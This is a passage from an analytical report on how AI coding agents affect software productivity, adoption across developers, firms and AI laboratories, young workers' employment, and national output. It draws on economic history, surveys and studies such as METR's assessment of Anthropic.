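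They don't recommend one-person teams as a general model either, because one absence could leave nobody who understands the product. They suggest two engineers and a part-time product strategist, but haven't tested this. The project ended before the late-2025 models came out, so newer agents might do better.

### The productivity J-curve

Setting up all these arrangements takes time that people can't spend building features. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how such preparation can distort measured productivity. A firm that adopts a technology with many uses, such as computers, also has to train people and develop new processes and products. Official statistics count the hours this takes, but often don't count the results as investment, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, the new skills and processes help produce output that the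 statistics do count, but the statistics omit them from the firm's inputs, so measured productivity is too high. The initial dip and later rise look like a J on a graph.

Suppose ten developers each finish four features a month. For three months, three of them stop building features to train their colleagues, write tests and design a new review process. The other seven work 10% faster with agents. After that, all ten build features 30% faster than they did originally.

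| | Before | First three months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers building features | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Features per month | 40 | 30.8 | 52 |
| Measured change in productivity | None | −23% | +30% |
| Change after counting the preparation | None | +7% | +20% |

The last row assumes that the preparation is worth the 12 features a month the three developers would otherwise have built, which raises the total from 30.8 to 42.8. After the preparation, the row subtracts the equivalent of four features a month for the use of the new tests and processes, as though the team were renting them, which reduces the total from 52 to 48.

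After three months, customers have received about 28 fewer features than they would have without the change, and the team needs a little over two more months to make up the shortfall. A reorganisation that never raises output could start with the same 23% fall, so a dip alone isn't evidence that gains will follow.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if investment in computers and software missing from the official figures had been counted. In a 2018 draft, they described AI's effect as small but growing.

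### Real losses in factories

Productivity can also actually fall, not just appear to fall in the statistics. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 with business records. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation on an index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs.

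The estimated loss was about 44% for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills. McElheran and colleagues don't think this applies to typical adopters. The estimate also isn't very stable, and had been about 60 percentage points in their April 2025 draft.

Stocks of half-finished goods grew as plants adopted AI. Plants also bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were having trouble adjusting. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked before. Early adopters later grew faster on average, and younger plants benefited most. But this comparison covers only businesses that survived, so it makes adoption look safer than it was. The study also lacked exact adoption dates, so it couldn't measure how long the losses lasted.

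Some of this could happen in software. Code waiting for review resembles a stock of half-finished goods, and an overloaded team may abandon careful review just as older plants abandoned good management. But the factory data end before coding agents existed, and industrial AI often has to work with machines, materials and robots. A software team can try an agent on one project and undo the result. Its losses should usually be smaller and shorter, so the percentages from factories probably don't predict losses at software firms well.

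There is also little direct evidence of a J-curve in software so far. Finished work didn't clearly rise at the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied, and a J-curve would require it to rise later.

### Lessons from electric motors

Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, as History News Network notes in summarising the economic historian Paul David's work. In 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!

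The gains from electricity were slow to come, largely because factories had been laid out for steam. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around it, and managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor kept this layout and gained almost nothing. The gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single storey, with the machines in the order the work needed.

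David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect this new kind of factory to the marked acceleration in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War. New management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s also contributed.

A company that gives every developer an agent but keeps the same handovers and approval meetings is doing something like replacing only the engine. The Itaú project supports this comparison, since much of the time it saved seems to have come from removing handovers.

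But a software company can reorganise without a new building. It can change who reviews code and reverse the change within a week. Agents can also do some of the redesign, such as writing missing tests or building the imitation services that StrongDM's team would probably never have built by hand. A company could therefore reorganise in months rather than decades, though old systems, legal responsibility and staff who disagree about their new roles will still slow it down.

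Coding agents also change faster than electric motors did. A team that designs its work around one model's weaknesses may have to redesign it for the next model. Frequent redesigns could cause several smaller dips in output instead of one large one, and keep some of the team busy with preparation for years.

### Results in the 2026 surveys

In McKinsey's survey, 25% of directors and more senior leaders said more than a quarter of their teams had at least doubled their productivity, while 30% said team productivity had fallen. The falls could be the start of a J-curve, but a single survey can't show whether those teams will recover.

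The gains were very uneven. About 80% of engineers reported an average gain of roughly 3%, while the top 20% averaged 55%, which makes the overall average about 13%. McKinsey says spending on agents and the systems around them can reach 20% of labour costs, in which case a 13% gain wouldn't pay for it. *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results* (Gross, 2026) describes another McKinsey report, which found that most enterprises were exceeding their AI budgets.

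McKinsey mainly argues that firms have to redesign their work. Its most successful group included 40% of the organisations that built AI into their workflows and changed people's roles, 27% of those that built it in without changing roles, and 17% of those that only experimented with tools. McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign. Well-managed firms may also be more likely both to change roles and to do well with AI, which would produce the same pattern even if the new roles made no difference.

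Atlassian, which makes Jira, surveyed more than 1,100 software practitioners and over 400 leaders. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Yet Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) reports that 87% of the practitioners agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster. Reviewing AI-written code created extra work for 65% of the developers, and about half said that meetings or searching for information slowed them down.

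This could mean that the extra work has used up much of the time saved. But different kinds of people may have responded in each year, and people who now rarely write code by hand may struggle to estimate how long it would take them to do so. Developers in METR's first experiment misjudged their time savings even though they were still doing many tasks without AI.

Atlassian also has a commercial interest in these results. SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) describes the company's product strategy as a bet that the real problem is everything developers do besides coding. In Atlassian's *The State of Teams 2026* (2026), 85% of IT and software workers said they lacked the time or capacity to coordinate with everyone, which is the problem its products are meant to solve. Its surveys shouldn't count as separate confirmation of McKinsey's argument, because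 both companies rely on people's impressions and profit if customers conclude that coding tools aren't enough. Atlassian may still be right, since independent studies also found delays outside coding.

### Hours and fatigue

Directing agents could be tiring even when it saves time. A developer who spends an hour on each task by hand finishes eight in an eight-hour day. If explaining each task to an agent and checking the result takes her 15 minutes, she can finish 32. She types much less, but she has to understand four times as many problems and has fewer easy stretches between decisions. McKinsey describes agents working "night shifts", so she may also have a lot of code to check in the morning.

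The extra checking is better documented than the fatigue. Engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey said they spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI output. Research by the business-software company Workday found that checking and correcting used up 37% to 40% of the time AI saved, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*.

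Evidence on working hours is much thinner. In McKinsey's most successful group, developers reported spending 19% less time on routine execution and 6% less on strategic work, which doesn't suggest longer days. But those figures don't cover everything developers do, and may omit time spent managing agents. In *The Half-Life of Knowing How*, paddo (2026) points out that the studies people usually quote on AI and burnout date from 2025, when developers mostly used AI as an assistant. paddo also cites newer figures on checking and mistrust of AI code, but these measure possible causes of exhaustion, not exhaustion itself.

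In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 33% of respondents were unhappy at work and 22% were happy, which was worse than the year before. The survey covered developers in 169 countries during a difficult job market, so their unhappiness may have little to do with supervising agents. Some developers in METR's first experiment found that working with AI took less effort.

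## How fast use spreads among developers, firms and AI laboratories

Before an organisation can redesign its teams around coding agents, some of its developers have to start using them. A developer working alone can start immediately, while a bank may need a year to approve them. AI laboratories have the newest models before anyone else.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The number of people using a new tool usually grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. This S-shaped pattern occurs even if the tool improves at a steady rate.

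The economic historian Paul David explained this pattern in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Reapers had existed since the 1830s, but few farmers in the American Midwest bought one before the 1850s. A reaper cost about the same per year whether the farmer had 20 acres of grain or 100, but it saved more in wages with every acre, so it paid only on farms above a certain size. David argued that wages rose relative to the price of a reaper in the 1850s, which lowered that size, while farmers were also planting more grain. Reapers became worth buying on many farms within a few years, although the machine itself had not changed suddenly.

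The same reasoning works for a firm and coding agents. Suppose approvals, test machines and training cost a firm F dollars a month, however much it uses the agents. Each task it delegates saves b dollars of staff time and costs k dollars to run. With n tasks a month, agents pay for themselves when

n > F / (b − k)

If F is $20,000, b is $30 and k is $10, the firm needs more than 1,000 suitable tasks a month. If better agents raise the saving per task, b, to $50 and F and k stay the same, it needs more than 500.

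How quickly adoption rises depends on how similar firms' thresholds are. Suppose agents become 10 points more useful every quarter, and the average firm adopts them at 50 points. The table compares two bell-shaped distributions of thresholds. About two-thirds of firms have thresholds between 40 and 60 points in the first distribution, and between 25 and 75 in the second.

| Usefulness of agents | Adoption, similar thresholds | Adoption, varied thresholds |
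|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 30 | 2% | 21% |
| 40 | 16% | 34% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 84% | 66% |
| 70 | 98% | 79% |
| 80 | 99.9% | 88% |

Adoption rises from 16% to 84% in half a year when adopters have similar thresholds, and in 15 months when their thresholds vary. Programmers working on their own projects probably have similar thresholds, since they need nobody's permission and a subscription costs them little. Firms differ much more in size, regulation and the age of their systems, so adoption among them should take longer.

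Other historians challenged David's account by pointing out that farmers could share or hire a reaper, so small farms weren't shut out. A small firm can likewise rent a ready-made environment for its agents and avoid much of F.

S-curves can also arise without thresholds. If people take up a tool only after seeing a colleague use it, adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from, and it slows at the end because there are few people left to persuade. The curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

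### Running costs

A reaper cost little to run once the farmer had bought it, but agents cost money on every task. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and an agent may process millions of tokens in a day. If running costs in the example rose from $10 to $20 per task, the firm would need 2,000 tasks a month to break even, instead of 1,000. At $30 per task, no firm would save money by using agents, whatever its size.

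Token bills can get very large. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes a Fortune report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The heaviest user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens would cost $1.4 million and the whole company's would cost $300 million a month. Meta may well have paid less. The figures also came from a dashboard on which employees competed to use the most tokens, so some of the use may have had little purpose.

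Most enterprises were exceeding their AI budgets in 2026, according to the McKinsey report mentioned earlier. Overspending shows that staff want to use agents, but not that the work is worth what it costs. Developers who don't pay for tokens will use agents for much smaller savings than their employer would accept, so use can spread faster than the firm would choose. When the firm sets a limit, developers have to stop using agents for the tasks that save the least. Adoption can then stall while the agents are still improving.

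### What the public counts measure

*Agentic Much?*, the widest count of agent use, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces such as instruction files and commits that name an agent as co-author. On 21 February 2026, it estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of them had adopted agents. An update put the range at 31.6% to 38.2% by the end of May, a rise of about three percentage points a month. If that pace continued, around half of such projects would have traces by the end of November.

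These figures count every project in which an agent has left any trace. A project with one agent commit counts the same as one where agents write everything, and it still counts if its developers later stop using agents. Some developers switch the traces off, so the figures can also miss projects that use agents. Adoption was higher in younger projects, but large, mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small ones. This is some evidence that agents have not spread only among hobbyists, though a large project also has more people who might try one.

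The share of work done with agents is much smaller than the share of projects that use them. Roughly a quarter of projects showed traces of agents in early 2026, while about 5% of public commits carried Claude Code's signature. Including other agents and unsigned work would raise the 5%, but much of the gap is probably due to projects that use agents only lightly.

Early use was light. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) gives further results from the Rochester study of agents' pull requests, which covered 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. The typical project had only one or two of these pull requests in the three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors had taken part in any of them. The 42% figure exaggerates how rare agent use was among active developers, because it counts everyone who had ever contributed to the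 main code, including people who left years ago.

Use is much higher in some large projects. Microsoft reports that GitHub's unattended agent opened 22.2% of Microsoft's pull requests in dotnet/runtime, an open-source project. A maintainer had to ask for each of the agent's pull requests, so maintainers delegated this work deliberately.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) measured AI-written code without relying on traces, by training a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI. They applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US and that the US lead over other countries is shrinking. An earlier version of the study put the shares for December 2024 at about 30% in the US, 24% in Germany and 12% in China. Although the study came out in *Science* in 2026, its headline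 figure mostly describes the use of autocomplete and chatbots before Claude Code existed.

AI was writing more than a quarter of these functions in the US before the supposed threshold of late 2025. Yet Daniotti and colleagues estimate that this raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6%. Experienced developers accounted for the gain, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit.

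Revenue is a more recent measure, and a stricter one because customers have to pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in the part of 2026 he covers. This does not necessarily mean that adoption is speeding up, because total growth can speed up even when no company's does. OpenAI has been growing about 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. Suppose OpenAI starts with $9 of revenue for every $1 of Anthropic's, and they keep growing 3.5 and 10 times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. The figures also cover every use of AI, and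 they rise when existing customers spend more.

### Microsoft's rollout in early 2026

Murphy-Hill and his two colleagues at Microsoft had usage records for tens of thousands of the company's engineers, so unlike these sources, they could show who had the chance to use an agent and decided not to. They studied two agents that run in a terminal, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, from 5 January to 29 April 2026. The engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for several years.

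To study adoption, the researchers looked only at Copilot CLI and left out engineers who had access to Claude Code. For each week, they compared engineers who hadn't yet tried the tool to estimate how their chance of trying it depended on what their colleagues had done in the previous two weeks. An engineer counted as staying with the tool after using it on at least five of the first 14 days. The table gives changes in the odds, compared with engineers with no such colleagues or no such activity.

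| Characteristic | Odds of trying the tool | Odds of staying with it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of engineers under the same manager's manager use it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager uses it | +82% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of regular review partners use it | +54% | Similar rise |
| Used Copilot in an editor on over 60 days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | Between −12% and −15% |
| Opened two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |

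A 216% rise in odds multiplies the odds by 3.16 but the probability by less. If an engineer with no colleagues using the tool had a 5% chance of trying it in a given week, an engineer surrounded by users would have a 14% chance.

The comparison allows for differences between weeks and between large divisions of the company, so a general rise in enthusiasm doesn't explain the result. But engineers under the same senior manager tend to do similar work, and they may have started at about the same time because the tool suited that work. Some managers may also have told their staff to use it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate influence from similarity. Still, thresholds of cost and benefit alone don't easily explain the pattern, and colleagues probably lower each other's thresholds by showing what works.

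Engineers who used Copilot heavily in their editors were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to stay with it. The researchers suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. The busiest coders were more likely both to try the new tool and to stay with it, which fits the idea that people with more suitable tasks gain more. Seniority mattered less. Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying the tool than mid-level ones, and length of service made hardly any difference.

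Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured the output of engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and had recently merged at least two pull requests. They forecast how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, using 15 months of earlier data and the records of engineers who never used either tool. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than forecast over nearly four months (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

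The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the two intervals overlap widely, so it didn't clearly fade. When the researchers ran the same analysis as though the rollout had begun in October 2025, they found a change of −1.1%, which suggests adopters hadn't already been pulling ahead by much. That estimate has an interval of about 10 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a moderate bias. People who start in the first week are also likely to be keener than later adopters, who may gain less.

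A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the tools on three days and 50% more when they used them on five or more. These figures are weaker evidence because an engineer neither uses an agent nor merges much code during a week of leave, and may do a lot of both in a week full of simple jobs.

In the same kind of comparison, engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's systems better. They disclose that their employer sells AI tools and owns GitHub. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move them to Copilot CLI. Use of an agent can therefore fall for reasons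 that have little to do with how useful developers find it.

Merged pull requests are only a proxy for useful output, because splitting work into smaller changes raises the count. Microsoft's 24% rise is close to the 23% rise in pull requests that Chen and Stratton found at 718 firms, where finished work didn't clearly increase.

This affects whether agents are worth their cost. Suppose an engineer costs the company $200,000 a year. If 24% more pull requests meant 24% more value, agents would be worth $48,000 a year for that engineer. By Demirer and colleagues' formula, the same increase in pull requests would mean only about 11% more releases, worth $22,000 a year, or roughly $1,800 a month. Ordinary use would probably cost less than that, but the $20,000 a month that StrongDM's team recommends spending is far more.

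### AI laboratories

The companies that build the models have the lowest barriers to using them. They don't need to buy access from another company, much of their work is code, and their staff can use new models before the public. METR had a rare chance to observe the effect of these advantages at Anthropic.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Most of the METR staff concluded, as mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been until October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

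The public part of the evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained on this score 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later rate look more impressive.

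The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

A lasting change in pace looks more likely than a single jump when newer, unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was one step up with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise no change in pace.

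METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, but it is less sure about the 80%, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so the models that programmers noticed in November were probably not mainly the product of AI speeding up its own development.

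For now, AI mostly helps people do the research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. The threshold argument therefore also applies here, to work that nobody would have done by hand. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, yet the models were improving only twice as fast. Staff probably exaggerated their speedup somewhat, but an experiment that takes an hour to write may also need days of computing time, and most ideas fail however quickly somebody tests them.

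METR's Thomas Kwa argues from the amount of code Anthropic produces that agents have more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. Others at METR disagree. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, and useful research needs the two in fixed proportion. If coding took no time, she could do twice as much of the other work, and would need only twice as much code. A much larger rise in code would mean either that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of the extra code adds little. Kwa's conclusion depends on how far the first explanation holds, which can't be determined from the amount of code.

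Readers can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

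Redacting the bottlenecks matters most for anyone trying to predict what comes next. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but without the details, outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked at any particular bottleneck.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its internal estimates. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called more than 2 plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

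### Will everyone else follow slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, the first use of those products, and the reorganisation that makes them productive. Methods can improve very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's wider effects to take decades, because people must learn new habits, organisations must change their procedures, and regulators and courts must respond. They expect particularly slow change where mistakes are dangerous.

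They also warn that counting users can overstate how much a tool is used. A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In the GitHub figures, the share of projects with any trace of an agent is likewise larger than the share of commits that an agent signed.

The opposing argument is that agents remove some of the obstacles to their own use, for instance by writing missing tests. In the earlier formula, this lowers the firm's fixed costs (F), while better models raise the saving per task (b). If F falls from $20,000 to $5,000 a month and b rises from $30 to $50, the number of tasks the firm needs to break even falls from 1,000 to 125 a month. With better models alone, it would fall only to 500. Todd describes another loop, in which higher revenue pays for more computing power,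 which AI companies use to build better models.

Agents can't do everything F includes. They can draft the documents for a security review, but somebody at the firm still has to accept the risk. In regulated firms, that step may account for most of the delay.

Adoption has been quick by historical standards. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive after nearly two decades, while Claude Code alone reached 5% of commits in about a year. About a third of the GitHub projects in *Agentic Much?* had traces of agents 15 months after Claude Code came out, but that figure counts every project that has tried an agent. Comparing it with motors' share of power would exaggerate how fast agents have spread, and the share of commits is a closer equivalent.

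Public software projects are about the easiest case for a coding agent. Their fast adoption is good evidence against the view that new tools always take decades to come into use, but weak evidence about how fast hospitals or government departments will adopt agents. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about the reorganisation that follows first use. A good test of whether agents speed up their own adoption would be to compare how long firms that started in 2025 and firms that start in 2026 take to move the same share of their work to agents. If agents do have this effect, the later firms should take less time, even after allowing for the better models they start with.

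While models improve this quickly, a firm using models even 18 months old has much less capable agents. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons double about 4.2 times in 18 months, so that firm's agents have a time horizon about one-eighteenth as long as the newest agents'. If the newest agents can complete tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, the firm's agents can complete tasks that take a person a little over two hours. The difference would be only about sixfold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and about 35-fold at the rate of one every three and a half months given in *METR Time Horizons*.

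The firm's output wouldn't be 18 times lower, since writing code is only part of its work. The gap may also close suddenly. A firm that finishes its approvals can usually connect to the newest agent the next day, just as a farmer who bought his first reaper in 1855 didn't have to start with the 1835 model. But the firm's tests, permissions and review habits may still be 18 months behind, and it has to develop those itself. A firm that has approved only one particular model has to repeat the approval process for each new release.

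## Effects on jobs, national output and productivity

A firm can also gain from coding agents by doing the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total or engineering employment at firms that adopted agents. They measured total employment from LinkedIn and engineering employment from activity on Jellyfish. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment or 13.8% in engineering employment.

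The study's limit on engineer losses is loose, since a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13. The limit on total staff losses is tighter but adds little, because engineers are usually a minority. If they are a fifth of the staff, losing 13.8% of them reduces the total by just under 2.8%, which the study also couldn't rule out. The data end in March 2026, only a few months after the late-2025 models came out.

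National figures don't show a collapse in demand for developers. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from a Stanford economics institute, reports that job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but more slowly than before. Postings don't always lead to hires, though, and their growth may look fast because they started from a low level.

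### Fewer young workers

The evidence of harm is strongest for people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than from lost jobs.

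Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows that employment among software developers fell substantially at ages 22 to 25, fell modestly in the next-youngest groups and grew at older ages. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at using written knowledge than knowledge that comes from practice. A new graduate mostly knows what is in textbooks, while an older developer also knows things about a company's systems that nobody documented.

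A November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, describes a similar shortage of hiring across white-collar work. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026.

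The 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that office employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. It is not a count of people who lost their jobs, and it covers far more than software.

SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among those least exposed. But unemployment figures can miss effects on people trying to enter an occupation. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

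### Interest rates, over-hiring or AI?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that will pay off years later, and much of the technology industry depends on such projects. Two studies that SIEPR cites found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. Remote work may also have made inexperienced staff less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly away from their colleagues.

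Coding agents can't have caused a fall in employment that began in 2022, because they weren't in common use until 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts that other factors probably caused the early declines. When it applies its fullest set of controls, the declines in AI-exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024.

AI better explains what happened later. The gap for young workers kept widening after interest rates had peaked, from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in June 2026. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

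The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. This is evidence that a slump in the technology industry alone doesn't explain the gap, but it also means that coding agents can't be the main cause of the overall gap. The gap widened steadily rather than jumping in late 2025, although firms often plan graduate hiring months ahead, so a response to the new models might not have shown up by June.

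Over-hiring during the pandemic could explain why firms then cut back, but not the whole white-collar shortfall, because correcting it should return employment to the old trend, not push it 1.5 million below. Higher interest rates, AI and a trend that was already slowing may also have contributed. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022, while output in those industries kept growing. That timing fits higher interest rates better than coding agents.

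### When cheaper software means more developers

If agents halve the work in each project, firms need half as many developers for the same projects, but customers may also order more projects. Suppose customers order 100 projects a year and each takes ten weeks of a developer's time. If agents reduce that to five weeks, customers would have to order 200 projects a year to keep the same number of developers employed.

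Whether new demand replaces the lost work depends partly on how far the price falls. If developers' time is 60% of a project's cost, halving that time lowers the total cost by 30%. Even if the seller passes on the whole saving, customers have to double their orders in response to a 30% price cut to replace the lost work. If developers' time were the entire cost, the price would halve and customers could double their orders without spending more. Costly reviews and approvals therefore make it harder for new demand to make up for the loss.

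Demand is most likely to grow that much where many useful projects used to be too expensive. A hospital might want hundreds of small tools for its departments, but it needs only one payroll system, however cheap such systems become. Demand for consumer apps seems limited so far, since the number of new apps has risen sharply without much increase in use.

More software also doesn't always mean more work for developers. Ashworth built his lighting-design application himself, and an accountant who builds her own reporting tool may never hire a developer for it. But some of these tools will eventually need a professional to maintain them.

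*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that commercial software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. The argument that cheaper software will create more jobs is therefore still mostly a prediction, at least for software that firms buy. The recent growth in developer job postings is consistent with that argument, but a general recovery in hiring would also produce it.

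### From developers to national output

A common way to estimate the effect on the whole economy is Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For a small improvement in one activity, it gives

gain in national output = share of GDP spent on the activity × gain in its productivity

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly $34 trillion. Suppose the US has two million developers who each cost their employers $200,000 a year, including benefits. Their total cost is then $400 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. If the real total is twice as high, the results double.

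If all these developers become 20% more productive, national output rises by 0.24% (1.2% × 20%), or about $80 billion a year. If their productivity doubles, output rises by 1.2%, or about $400 billion a year.

The estimated effect on national output depends heavily on which productivity gain you use. The 20% figure matches the rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found among GitHub developers who adopted supervised agents. Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12% for finished work would add only 0.14% to national output. Using the 741% rise in lines of code would give an increase of nearly 9%, which is absurd because most of the extra lines did not become additional useful software.

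The gain is also a one-off rise in the level of output. If developers took two years to become 20% more productive, annual growth would be about 0.12 percentage points higher for those two years and then return to normal.

The theorem is reliable only for small improvements. Developers who are twice as productive can make the same software with half the effort, which saves 0.6% of GDP. The other 0.6% in the estimate depends on the additional software being as valuable as what firms were already buying. The additional software is probably less valuable, because firms tend to pay for the most useful projects first.

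### The weak-link limit

The economist Charles Jones, whose work Demirer and colleagues build on, argues that an economy is limited by its weak links, the tasks that AI doesn't improve. The formula for successive stages of software production can also describe this. Let s be the share of spending on the tasks that AI improves and A the factor by which their output grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output grows by a factor of

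1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

As A grows without limit, s/A approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − s). With s at 1.2%, that is 1/0.988, so even free and unlimited software development would raise national output by only 1.2%.

| Rise in developers' productivity | Hulten's theorem | Weak-link formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.2% |

The two methods give nearly the same results when developers' productivity rises slightly. The results differ more as the gain grows, because additional software is worth less when the economy has no more doctors, lorries or managers to use it with.

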